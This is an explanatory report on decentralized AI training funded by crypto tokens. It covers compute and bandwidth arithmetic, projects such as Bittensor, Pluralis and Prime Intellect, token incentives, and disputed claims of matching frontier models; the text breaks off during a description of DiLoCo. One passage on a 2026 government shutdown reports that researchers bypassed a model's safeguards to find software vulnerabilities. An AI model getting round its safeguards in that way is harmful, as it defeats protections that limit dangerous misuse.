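# Crypto-funded decentralized AI training: claims and measured results

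## What decentralized training is and who pays for it

Decentralized training means training one AI model on machines in many places, under several owners, over the ordinary internet. The term as used here excludes training runs that large technology companies spread across their own data centres, which they connect with dedicated fibre. Since 2024 a handful of projects have trained language models over the internet with money from crypto tokens (tradable digital coins) or from investors in them. The people behind these projects say the method will lead to open artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), models as good as those of the leading laboratories, and AI that no one can shut down.

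### How training works and how to measure it

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next text token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers measure training data in text tokens. The model's output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are usually billions of numbers that training adjusts.

Pretraining is the first stage and usually the largest. It starts with random weights and trains them on a large amount of text. At each step the computer predicts the next token at many places in the text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Post-training starts from an existing model and trains it further, either on examples of good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and a program scores them.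 The distinction matters for judging what a project has achieved, because when a team post-trains someone else's model, most of the computing has already been done by others. In both stages developers occasionally save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. If they publish a checkpoint, anyone can download and test it.

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every text token, a simple rule comes close:

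training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × text tokens

The six comes from counting operations. To process one text token, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or four more. Training a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens would therefore take about 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹, or 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁴ operations per second would need 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks. A hundred such chips would need about 17 hours if they could share the work perfectly.

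Real runs are larger. INTELLECT-1, an early decentralized model from the company Prime Intellect, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion text tokens, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. That comes to 6 × 10²² FLOP, a hundred times the invented example.

### Why training normally happens in one building

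The hundred chips could share the work perfectly only if exchanging results took no time. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, each chip holds a full copy of the model and works on its own portion of the text. At the end of every step, the chips have to average their proposed changes, one number for each parameter, before any can begin the next step. *GPT@home*, an essay by Gensyn, one of the crypto projects, gives the example of a model with 1 billion parameters, for which each chip must share 2 gigabytes of data at every step. Sharing that much data takes at least 16 seconds over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, while the whole step takes less than one second in a data centre.

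Data centres manage this with special wiring. *Agora*, a technical report from the company Pluralis Research (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026), gives speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second for links between chips inside one server and tens of gigabytes per second for links between servers. Epoch AI assumes a typical consumer upload speed of 60 megabits (7.5 megabytes) per second, which is thousands of times slower than the links between servers.

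Epoch AI shows what this would mean for a large model, using DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion text tokens in batches of about 63 million, so the run took some 235,000 steps. At each step a machine would have to send and receive one 32-bit number per parameter:

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 megabits per second ≈ 8 days

Over 235,000 steps, that comes to about 5,000 years. Adding machines would not help, since each would still have to pass the full set of changes through its own connection. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that would allow an exchange within ten minutes has around 600 million parameters. The 5,000-year figure is for data-centre methods used unchanged over home connections. None of the projects does this, so the figure shows the size of the problem and does not predict how long a real run would take.

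Besides slow connections, decentralized training has to cope with machines that drop out and differ from one another. Chips ordinarily train in lockstep, so one failure holds up all the others. When Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours. Meta could restart from a checkpoint each time because its hardware stayed in place. Avraham and colleagues point out that this doesn't work when the machines belong to strangers who may leave every few minutes, because the run would be constantly restarting. The machines also differ in speed and memory, and lockstep training can go only as fast as the slowest one.

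Earlier projects that pooled strangers' computers did not face these problems to the same degree. SETI@home, which began in 1999 and had more than 5 million participants at its peak, searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. Each volunteer's computer received a batch of data it could analyse alone, and Gensyn notes that participants never needed to communicate with one another. Training a single model can't be divided this way because the model's parts depend too closely on each other.

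Organisers can get round the bandwidth limit in two main ways. They can have each machine train on its own for many steps and then send only the net change, in compressed form. Or they can split the model's layers among the machines, with each machine passing its intermediate results to the next.

### The projects and their funding

A participant in a decentralized run is called a peer, and may be one graphics card in someone's home or a server with eight or more. A run is whitelisted if only peers approved by the organisers may join, and permissionless if anyone who meets published technical conditions may join. If those conditions require every peer to hold the whole model, a peer training a large model in practice needs a server with several data-centre chips, which few individuals own.

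The table shows the projects as of late 2026. Several have trained under more than one set of rules, and for those the table names the run.

| Project | What it trains | Who may take part | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bittensor: Templar, later Teutonic | Language models from scratch, up to 72 billion parameters under Templar | Permissionless | Crypto token in circulation (TAO) |
| Bittensor: IOTA | Language models from scratch, with layers split among peers | Permissionless | Crypto token in circulation (TAO) |
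| Nous Research: Psyche | Language models from scratch, among them Consilience (40 billion parameters) | Whitelisted for Consilience | Venture money, partly from crypto funds |
| Prime Intellect | INTELLECT-1 from scratch (10 billion parameters); INTELLECT-2 by post-training (32 billion) | Whitelisted for INTELLECT-1, permissionless for INTELLECT-2 | Venture money, now mostly from outside crypto; ownership stakes on a blockchain planned |
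| Pluralis Research | Pluralis-8B from scratch (8.6 billion parameters), with layers split among peers | Permissionless | Venture money, largely from crypto funds; crypto token possible |
| Gensyn | Post-training by reinforcement learning (RL Swarm) | Permissionless | Crypto token in circulation (AIGENSYN), after venture money from crypto funds |

Bittensor is the project most fully built around a coin. It is a network of "subnets", each with its own task and rules for rewarding participants in the network's coin, TAO. Templar ran on Subnet 3 until its team, Covenant AI, left Bittensor in April 2026 (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, 2026). Four days later, the subnet had a new training mechanism and the name Teutonic, according to *Teutonic Is Live*, an article on TAO Daily, a site for Bittensor enthusiasts. IOTA runs on Subnet 9 and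 comes from the company Macrocosmos AI. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)*, a paper by the company's researchers Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues (2025), describes its design.

Gensyn also has a coin, though it is less closely tied to training. *Gensyn's Vision*, a profile by the crypto exchange Binance, puts the company's total fundraising at over $80 million, including a $43 million round in 2023 led by a16z crypto, the crypto arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. The coin entered circulation on 29 April 2026, with about 13% of its fixed supply of 10 billion available. By then, Gensyn's public test network had processed more than 230,000 AI model training runs. But the first application on the live network, Delphi, is a prediction market, where people trade on the outcome of events and AI models settle the results. The underlying protocol is meant to support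 open training.

Pluralis has raised far less. Weiss (2025), in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*, reported that the crypto investor CoinFund and the general venture firm Union Square Ventures led the round. The investors bought shares and a warrant, which gives them the right to receive coins if Pluralis ever issues any. The company had no product at the time. By 2026 it had completed Pluralis-8B, a 40-day training run on 500 billion text tokens. The run used 330 contributors' machines, most of them consumer graphics cards. By the rule of six, it took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, a little under half as much as INTELLECT-1.

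"Crypto-funded" now only loosely describes the remaining two companies. Nous Research raised $90 million in October 2026. *Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) lists Robot Ventures, which specialises in crypto, among the investors, but also Nvidia, Samsung, Menlo Ventures and Microsoft's venture fund. The money is for a business version of Hermes, a program that carries out tasks for its user with whatever model the user picks. Hermes does not depend on Psyche, the company's network for decentralized training, so the round is poor evidence that investors are paying for such training.

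Prime Intellect has moved in a similar direction. In July 2026 it raised $130 million from a group led by Radical Ventures that included Nvidia, Intel and Dell, bringing its total to more than $150 million, according to Silicon Valley Daily's *NVIDIA, Intel, Dell Invest in Prime Intellect* (2026). The company reports over 6,000 customers and annualized revenue of more than $100 million from selling computing power and tools for training and running models. Palazzolo, in *Neocloud Prime Intellect Acquires Startup To Speed Up Inference*, calls it a "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud company that rents out AI chips, and puts its July valuation at $1 billion. Its most recent large model in Epoch AI's survey, INTELLECT-3, was trained in a centralized setting.

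### How a crypto token can pay strangers

A network can pay people it hasn't hired by issuing its own coin, which has a market price. Software creates new coins and sends them to the peers that did useful work, and the owners of those peers can sell the coins to cover electricity and hardware. Establishing who did the work is difficult. In the design that Quinque and colleagues describe for IOTA, a coordinating program assigns each registered peer a layer of the model. A validator, a program that scores what peers submit, then picks a peer at random and without notice, repeats part of its calculations and compares the results. If they match, the peer receives a score equal to the number of backward passes it has completed, which are the calculations that show how the model's parameters should change. The score falls to zero after a fixed period, so a peer has to keep working to keep earning.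 The network distributes coins in proportion to these scores. If peers completed 1,000 valid passes in a period and one of them did 10, that peer would receive 1% of the coins.

Subnet 9 was previously a contest in which each participant trained a whole model alone and the best model won the reward. Quinque and colleagues write that this encouraged people to hoard their models. Paying participants by the amount of work they do removes that motive and makes a joint model possible, but it ties their income to the price of the coin, TAO. When TAO fell 15% on the news of Covenant AI's departure, before partly recovering, the pay of anyone receiving it that day lost the same share of its value.

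Pluralis and Prime Intellect have described another form of payment, in which contributors receive a share in the model. Variant, an investor in Pluralis, presents this in *Investing in Pluralis Research* as a way to attract computing power and data before there is revenue to pay for them. Sacra's *Tokenized Ownership of Trained Models* describes a similar plan from Prime Intellect, in which one party might supply chips, another data and a third code, and each would hold a stake recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly.

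Such a share is worth something only if the model can earn money, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download for free. Pluralis therefore splits the layers among peers so that no participant ever holds the complete weights. Avraham and colleagues argue that the model's value then stays with the people who trained it, since users would have to go through their network to run it. Contributors under this scheme receive no money for their computing until users pay for the model or someone buys their stake.

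## The case its builders make

The people who build and fund decentralized training make four claims, often together. They say that the public will jointly build advanced AI, that its models will match those from data centres, that no one will be able to censor the models or shut them down, and that contributors will own the result. None of these guarantees the others. A network could produce an open model far weaker than the best closed ones, or a strong model that one company can still switch off. Nearly everyone making the claims also holds shares or coins that would gain value if the projects succeeded.

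### Open AI built in common

In April 2024 Olaf Carlson-Wee, founder of the crypto investment firm Polychain, said that Bittensor "builds an open-source and public artificial intelligence". Polychain then held about $200 million of Bittensor's coin, according to Fortune (2024). Barry Silbert, whose company Digital Currency Group has also invested in Bittensor, said at a conference in September 2025, "I want to open up the development and the access to AI." By then he had started a separate company, Yuma, devoted to Bittensor (Fortune, 2025). According to a guide to the network that Fortune (2025) published that December, the ambition is a supercomputer bigger than any government or corporation could build.

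Alexander Long of Pluralis stated the goal most fully in his July 2024 essay *Decentralized Training Looms*, where he calls for an "open, uncensored, decentralized, publicly owned, maximal utility competitor to the emerging oligopoly" of companies that make large models.

The builders' case stems from a worry about concentration. In an essay that seems to date from 2024, Gensyn noted that OpenAI had reportedly spent over $3 billion on training that year and that Anthropic expected single runs to cost $10 billion from 2025, with $100 billion models not far behind. If only a few companies can pay such sums, they will control the leading AI systems. Gensyn argued that this prospect should concern people whatever they think of AI itself.

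Gensyn also expects concentration to slow research. Academics can't test good ideas at scale, and a laboratory that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a run has to earn the money back, which discourages it from sharing what it learned or trying something unusual. The essay quotes François Chollet, then at Google, who thought that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) had stalled and bet that an outsider would make the next breakthrough. Gensyn argues that cheap shared computing would let such outsiders move beyond today's language models, "as many believe necessary to reach AGI". It therefore sees many more people running experiments, rather than one enormous public model, as the route to open AGI.

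The Templar team on Bittensor defines openness first by who may take part. "Anyone in the world can participate freely, with no approval process required," the team wrote in *Checkpoint-One*, an autumn 2025 progress report on its 72-billion-parameter model. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), the paper on the finished model, argues that earlier projects fell short of democratizing AI because they admitted only whitelisted contributors.

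### Matching the data centres

Builders differ a good deal in how strongly they claim parity. Lidin and colleagues, who trained Covenant-72B, are careful. They call it "broadly competitive" with models of similar size trained in data centres, and conclude that permissionless training "can approach the quality of standard centralized runs at similar scale". They compare it with K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, and Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. They warn that these comparisons are "not fully controlled", because the models differ in data, training recipes and number of text tokens. They do not claim to have matched the frontier models of March 2026, when the paper appeared.

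The team made a stronger claim in its earlier progress report. It compared the first checkpoint with K2 checkpoints from a similar stage of training and found that its own was ahead on two tests and slightly behind on two others. From this, Templar concluded that the run was probably "matching the quality of centralized training".

Bittensor's enthusiasts go further. The software engineer Dora Noda wrote in *Bittensor's DeepSeek Moment* that the model "outperformed Meta's LLaMA-2-70B", and that 70 strangers had trained it with "consumer GPUs and home internet connections". But in the paper, Lidin and colleagues expected every peer to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which are made for data centres.

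Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves was more modest at the launch in March 2026. According to TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI's TGIF*, he granted that a model of this size might not rival the latest frontier systems but said it mattered as the first of its kind. Sam Dare, the founder of Covenant AI, pointed out that the team had gone from 1 billion parameters to 72 billion in nine months. The hope is that this growth will continue, eventually to a trillion parameters, and close the gap with frontier models sooner than most people expect. That gap was large in 2025, when Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized models had used about a thousandth of the training compute of frontier models.

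Jake Brukhman heads CoinFund, which backs Pluralis. His article *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Brukhman, 2026), dated 27 July, describes a race already under way, with decentralized networks as a third competitor beside the United States and China, "closing the gap faster than either". Its introduction says that independent contributors are "training frontier-scale models outside any corporate data center" and that the eventual winner may not be a nation. Two years earlier, Long went further, arguing that if larger models continue to be better, decentralized training could produce the best models, because it could gather several orders of magnitude more computing power than any single company.

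### Idle chips and slow connections

Both forecasts need an enormous supply of chips, and the builders think most of them already exist. *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* (Jones, 2026), an article for the crypto site Brave New Coin, reports that Brukhman told audiences over the preceding year that the world had more than enough idle ordinary graphics chips to train frontier models and lacked only the algorithms to coordinate them. Steeves has pointed to university clusters between jobs, underused company servers, home mining rigs and gaming PCs. Steffen Cruz, a co-founder of Macrocosmos, makes a similar case in TAO Daily's *Eyes on AI* (2026), which sums it up as a warning that the big laboratories' data centres may prove "the wrong bet".

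The builders' favourite precedent is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their home computers to simulate how proteins fold. During the COVID-19 pandemic it reached 2.4 exaFLOPS (2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) on 2 million devices, which Gensyn puts at fifteen times the power of the largest supercomputer then. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also compared decentralized training to Folding@home in *Jensen Huang LIVE* (2026), the All-In Podcast episode of 19 March. Nvidia invested in Prime Intellect and Nous Research later that year.

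Long and Gensyn both accept that volunteers would not be enough. Long estimated that Folding@home at its peak had about a hundredth of the computing power that Meta alone planned to buy in 2024. They propose paying people instead. The precedent is Bitcoin, whose "miners" run machines around the clock to earn coins. Long put Bitcoin's electricity use in 2022 at 150 terawatt-hours, an average of about 17 gigawatts. The 350,000 chips Meta planned to buy would draw 0.24 gigawatts, about one seventieth as much. Long compared electricity because Bitcoin machines do a different kind of arithmetic and can't train models. The comparison therefore shows how much hardware a coin can attract, but not whether a coin could attract hardware suited to training. Ethereum is a closer parallel because it ran on graphics chips, several million of them according to Gensyn, before it gave up mining.

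Long also used Bitcoin to answer the objection that no swarm of machines could be big enough. The essay addresses three other standard objections, of which slow connections are the most serious. Long granted that methods designed for data centres fail over the internet, but called this a fault of the methods. Researchers had already trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters over links of 200 megabits per second, at roughly half the normal speed, by splitting its layers among the machines. This approach suits large models because computation grows faster than communication. Doubling a layer's width roughly quadruples the work each machine does per text token, but only doubles the data it sends to the next machine. Long expected heavier compression to make the remaining slowdown negligible.

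Covenant-72B shows how far engineers have since taken the other approach, in which every peer holds the full model. Each peer trains alone for 30 steps and then sends a pseudo-gradient, the net change it has made to the weights. It divides the change into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest in each block, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. An uncompressed block would take 32 bits per number, so the saving is:

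(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

Peers exchange data only once in 30 steps and leave out small changes, so they send about 4,400 times less data than they would by sharing everything at every step. Each peer keeps the changes it left out and adds most of them to the next round. Templar reported that communication added only 6% to the run's time. The builders see results like this as evidence that bandwidth is an engineering problem well on the way to being solved.

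Another objection is that ordinary devices are too small for large models. Long answered that a device needs to hold only part of a model. A single layer of Llama 3 70B takes up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a home graphics card, and programmers know how to divide layers that don't fit. Some consumer machines have more memory than data-centre chips. Apple's M3 Max can have 128 gigabytes and Nvidia's H100 has 80, though the H100 reads its memory about eight times as fast. Long admitted that many small machines might use more energy for the same work.

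Long listed several ways decentralized training could save money. Scattered machines need no central cooling, which Long put at about 40% of a data centre's operating expenses, and they can sit next to cheap power sources such as landfill gas. Idle time also matters less when the owner bought the machine for something else. But Long mainly argued that cost is secondary. Users can easily switch to a better model, so the best one takes most of the market, and its income can repay an expensive training run.

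Covenant AI's run still needed data-centre chips. According to TAO Daily, the team's next step is HeteroLoco, a method that would group unequal machines into "islands" that work together locally before exchanging results with the rest of the network. Owners of single graphics cards could then pool them and divide the reward, much as small Bitcoin miners do.

### The shutdown of June 2026

The claim that closed AI can be switched off was mostly hypothetical until the summer of 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a few approved partners. Both went offline three days later.

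Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government, citing national security, told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter ordering the suspension, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

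The order did not require a shutdown for Americans, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect at once and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The order was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The government restored some US organisations' access to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department kept the option of reimposing the restrictions (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

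Crypto investors took the order as proof of their case. Jones called the sequence of events "the entire argument for decentralized AI". Bittensor's coin rose by as much as 30% within twelve hours, though it soon lost much of the gain. In a panel discussion covered by the crypto news site The Defiant in *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI* (June 2026), Brukhman said that users' "access to AI is at will", subject to private companies and "the whim of the government". He blamed the corporate form, because officials can put pressure on a company. The asset manager Grayscale, which runs a Bittensor fund, told clients that the episode showed how centrally advanced AI is controlled, and pointed to Bittensor as an alternative.

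TAO Daily's *The US Export Control on Fable 5 and Mythos* (June 2026) states that closed models can be withdrawn at a government's demand, but "Open-source models running on decentralized networks cannot". The article describes the investment as "zero or four-figure $TAO".

Galaxy (2026), a crypto finance company, made a narrower case to its clients on 15 June. It wrote that the simplest protection against losing access to a model is to download one with open weights and run it yourself, which requires "no crypto at all". That protects access only to models already released. The case for decentralized training therefore has to rest on future models, which a government could prevent by stopping the company that trains them, or which the company could keep closed. Galaxy thought that some crypto projects offered further protection, and gave Pluralis as its example.

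### Owning a share of the model

In Pluralis's design, which it calls Protocol Learning, no participant holds the whole model. Galaxy argued that this leaves no one who could "realign, alter, or revoke the model after the fact". On this view, splitting up the weights protects users as well as the contributors' investment.

The economic argument starts from the fact that open models are free, which Jones calls "wonderful for users and ruinous for whoever pays the training bill". Brukhman sees the same problem in China's open models, which, according to the article, about 80% of American AI start-ups now build on. A company that gives its models away has to fund the next one from some other source, and it may one day stop. A network owned by its contributors could use the income from one model to train the next. Gensyn had imagined something similar in its essay: "Individuals could own a piece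 of the models they create."

Projects with this goal can mean opposite things by "open". Covenant AI published the weights of Covenant-72B under a licence that lets anyone copy and use them, so the model would remain available even if the network disappeared. Pluralis invites anyone to help train its model but gives no one the complete weights.

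## The case against, and the points in dispute

Sceptics mostly accept the engineering behind Covenant-72B and similar models. They object that the models are small and out of date, that developers compare them with models they can outperform, and that a project with a crypto token can profit from announcing a model regardless of its quality.

### Old models and chosen opponents

In *ImportAI 449*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark described Covenant-72B as a standard language model that people would have been pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024, but that "might be a bit old fashioned in 2026". Clark estimated that the run used about 160 chips, from 20 peers with eight each, while developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of thousands. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a loose competitor of Covenant AI, but his chip count follows from what Covenant AI published. Frontier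 runs therefore use at least sixty times as many chips, which contradicts the claim by BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain services company, that "decentralized AI training at frontier scale is now economically and technically viable".

The choice of comparison models can also be criticized. Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with K2 and Llama 2 70B, but they built it in the style of Llama 3, Llama 2's successor, and used the tokenizer from Google's later Gemma 3. Covenant-72B therefore benefited from know-how that was not available when Llama 2 was built. Even so, it beat K2 on only three of the seven reported tests and Llama 2 70B on only two.

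Publicity for Covenant-72B emphasized the tests on which it beat other models. TAO Daily's *Templar's Covenant-72B Becomes the Largest Decentralized LLM Training Run Ever Completed* highlighted MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which the model beat both models it was compared with. In a thread started by the user bilsbie on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, one of the model's makers cited its results on a set of science questions and, for the chat version, on tests of mathematics and following instructions. The post did not mention that K2's chat version scored slightly higher on MMLU.

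Lidin and colleagues suggest that Covenant-72B lost some tests mainly because of differences in data and training recipes, rather than because of its decentralized training method. A sceptic can reply that the same differences might explain the tests it won. For instance, the run ended with 14.2 billion tokens of selected, higher-quality text, about 27% of it instructions. However, in small experiments on identical data, the team's method also did better than ordinary training on the tests where Covenant-72B was strong, which partly answers the objection.

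A better defence of the comparison is that the models are similar in size and training compute. By the rule of six, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, against 5.5 × 10²³ for K2 and 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2 70B. Testing whether the method works requires comparing similar models, so a 2026 frontier model would not be a useful baseline. The sceptics' objection applies only when someone uses these scores to argue that decentralized training is catching up with the leading laboratories.

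Some of the publicity also fits poorly with the technical record. TAO Daily said the run stayed near its peer limit throughout, and took this as proof that open participation can sustain long training runs "without centralized coordination". Lidin and colleagues write that participation was low enough to disrupt their schedule. They had planned to shrink the size of the model's adjustments steadily, but a central team decided to hold it flat for 13,500 steps so that the run could reach its target number of text tokens.

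### What a coin rewards

TAO traded at $272 in mid-December 2025, according to Fortune, and at around $180 at the start of March 2026, the month Covenant AI presented its model. By 24 March the price had passed $332, up about 84% from the start of the month, according to yyctrader's *Bittensor Subnet Tokens Surge as TAO Rally Boosts Ecosystem*. Each subnet also has its own coin, which trades against TAO. Templar's rose 444% in a month, to a total value of $137 million.

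yyctrader's article gave Covenant-72B as the main cause of the rise in Bittensor's coin, TAO, but there were others. MEXC, a crypto exchange, pointed out that Grayscale's Bittensor trust began reporting to the US securities regulator on 14 March. The coins of subnets unconnected to the model also rose, one of them by 440%. On the All-In Podcast of 19 March, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya asked Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, about the training run and gave the model's size as 4 billion parameters instead of 72 billion, a mistake Zacharia noted in *Chaos, correction, and Jensen*, an issue of a Bittensor newsletter. Huang did not recommend the coin, yet it jumped 28%, according to Digital Money Box's *Bittensor (TAO) Surges 28% As Nvidia CEO Huang Praises Open AI Models*. Probably few of the buyers were weighing technical details.

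On Bittensor, publicity can turn into funding through the rules of the network itself. Bittensor's *Emission*, a page of its official guide, explains how the network divides newly created TAO among the subnets. Since June 2026 each subnet's share has depended on the price of its own coin:

share = p × (1 − b) ÷ the sum of p × (1 − b) over all eligible subnets

Here p is a moving average of the coin's price in TAO, and b is the fraction of peers' rewards that the subnet has withheld. Suppose no subnet withholds anything, all the average prices add up to 1.4 TAO, and one subnet's coin averages 0.05 TAO. That subnet's share is 3.6%, or about 129 of the 3,600 TAO created each day. If good publicity doubles the coin's average price and the others don't change, the subnet's share rises to 6.9%, or about 248 TAO a day.

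The team can't spend this money directly. The network either adds the new TAO to a pool where people trade the subnet's coin or uses it to buy that coin, and both make the coin easier to sell at a good price. The subnet's owner receives 18% of the newly issued subnet coins and the peers receive 41%, so their income rises with the coin's price even if no customer has paid for the model. Under the different rule in force when Covenant AI made its announcement, a subnet's share depended on how much TAO holders put into it minus what they took out, so publicity could also help by attracting deposits.

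Gaspar's *State of Bittensor* describes how subnets adapted to that rule. Some of the largest spent all or most of their revenue buying back their own coins. In April 2026, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the rewards meant for their peers, which kept those peers from selling them. Gaspar owns a company that analyses subnets and declares a financial interest in Bittensor's popularity, so there is little reason to suspect that the report exaggerates these problems. When Covenant AI left the network that month, it sold all its subnet coins, and their prices fell by as much as 40% almost at once. Gaspar puts TAO's fall at 24% within hours, compared with 15% in The Block's headline. The team sold within weeks of announcing its model, so its proceeds did not depend on what the model might later prove to be worth.

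Customers supply much less of the money. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that Bittensor's leading subnet, Chutes, paid out 20 to 40 times as much in coins as it earned from customers. Chutes runs finished models and doesn't train them, so the ratio is weak evidence about the cost of training. Wu also compares such subsidies to the early losses of the big cloud companies. The poor quality of the figures is more worrying. Wu puts Bittensor's revenue at $43 million for the first quarter of 2026, while Gaspar gives an annualized figure of just over $17 million, about a tenth of Wu's rate. The two may be counting different things. No independent body checks how much computing power these networks have. On io.net, a network that rents out chips, Wu found 327,000 registered devices but only 2,000 to 7,000 active on a typical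 day.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, is harsher. It endorses the view that most AI coins serve mainly for speculation and offer an "illusion of decentralized AI", partly because most of the computing happens outside the blockchain. That is also true of Covenant-72B, but the objection is weak because training a large model on a blockchain would be impractical. The survey's own figures are poor evidence about training because they come from 13 projects dominated by a platform for AI agents.

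These price movements show that people in these projects have an incentive to overstate, not that anyone said anything false. A reader should discount their announcements accordingly. People with this incentive don't always overstate, however. Lidin and colleagues had as much to gain from a rising coin as anyone at Covenant AI, and their paper is far more careful than the publicity around it. Founders of companies without a coin also profit from good publicity, though they usually can't sell their holdings to the public the same week.

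### Behind the frontier but still important

Some analysts accept most of the sceptics' criticisms of today's models but still think the method matters. Epoch AI agrees with the builders about the engineering. In a December 2025 survey, it concluded that slow connections would not limit the size of training runs anytime soon, and that the techniques for coping with them reduced quality only modestly. It was more doubtful about the supply of chips. Frontier companies can build more efficient data centres and have little reason to train over the internet, so the chips would have to come from everyone else, and Epoch AI thought smaller projects were unlikely to gather enough of them this decade. The coins are supposed to solve this problem, so it matters whether they reward useful computing or merely attention.

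Clark's view shifted somewhat as results came in. In April, Clark (2025) wrote that if models like INTELLECT-2 turned out to be good and generated economic value, "loose federations of organizations" might join the race to artificial general intelligence. After Covenant-72B, Clark thought distributed training had produced "some non-trivial models that have vague utility". Clark still called the technology important to track, and could imagine many such models running on people's own devices while the largest models stayed in the cloud.

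The reason to track decentralized training is political. In *Import AI 439*, responding to Epoch AI's survey, Clark called it "a political technology". About five companies could then afford to train a competitive model in any six-month period, but no university, government or independent group could. Pooling chips would let such groups take part. On this view, a network could change who has a say in AI even if its models stayed well behind the best ones, and it would matter more as the gap narrowed. Epoch AI also thought these networks could produce larger open models that trail the frontier, and would limit what regulators can achieve by monitoring large data centres.

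The Decentralization Research Center, which studies decentralized institutions, reached a similar position in October 2026. Its report *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, draws on 36 interviews with people who build or study such alternatives, three case studies by builders, and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards. The report found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training "remain concentrated", while working alternatives exist everywhere else. The finding of concentration carries more weight because the center favours decentralization and many of its sources build alternatives. The report also found that the alternatives "do not depend on matching the frontier". If so, the case for decentralized AI doesn't require Brukhman's forecast that networks will win the race. But a project that raises money on that forecast can't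 use this argument when it fails to catch up.

### The points in dispute

The disagreements come down to seven questions, and different evidence bears on each.

- Does the method lose quality? Comparing finished models from different teams can't settle this. Someone has to train the same design on the same text twice, once in the ordinary way and once with rare, compressed exchanges. The loss might grow with the size of the model or the number of peers, so the test needs repeating at several scales.

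- How good are the released models? Here the useful evidence is a full set of scores under identical test conditions, including the tests a model lost. The opponents should include open models of the same date as well as those with similar training compute.

- Did the projects complete the runs they announced? A completed run leaves a final checkpoint and a count of text tokens that outsiders can compare with the original target. For a model built on someone else's weights, it also matters how much of the computing was new.

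- Has anyone outside the projects checked? Repetition can look like confirmation. yyctrader described the MMLU score of Covenant-72B as "confirmed" by a paper, but the model's own makers wrote that paper. An outsider who downloaded the weights and reran the tests could confirm the scores. Confirming how the model came about would take more, such as records of what each peer sent.

- Is the gap to the frontier closing? Brukhman and Epoch AI can both point to rapid growth, but growth from a tiny base can mislead. If small runs grew twentyfold in a year and frontier runs fivefold, a gap of 1,000 times would shrink to 250 times, while the absolute difference in computing would still grow about fivefold. The best evidence is the training compute of completed runs set against frontier models of the same date, together with scores on the same tests.

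- Who controls a run? Open entry doesn't answer this. One has to find out who can change the code, choose whose work counts, stop the payments or end the run, and whether the network carries on when its founders quarrel or leave. Written rules are weaker evidence here than what happened in an actual dispute.

- Could this kind of training avoid rules that work by tracking chips? That depends on how capable a model people can train without a large cluster, and on whether the peers' own machines are big enough for regulators to notice. It also depends on whether a run needs organisers, companies or services that a government could find and order to stop.

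## What training over the internet costs in quality and speed

Peers that train a model over slow connections save bandwidth by exchanging results rarely and leaving out most of each result. Both methods can make the model worse, because for much of the run each peer works from weights that differ slightly from everyone else's. The remaining exchanges take time, and the chips may sit idle during them. Researchers judge quality mainly by the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

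### DiLoCo: training alone and then averaging

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, is a compressed version of it. A round of DiLoCo has four steps:

1. All peers start from the same weights.
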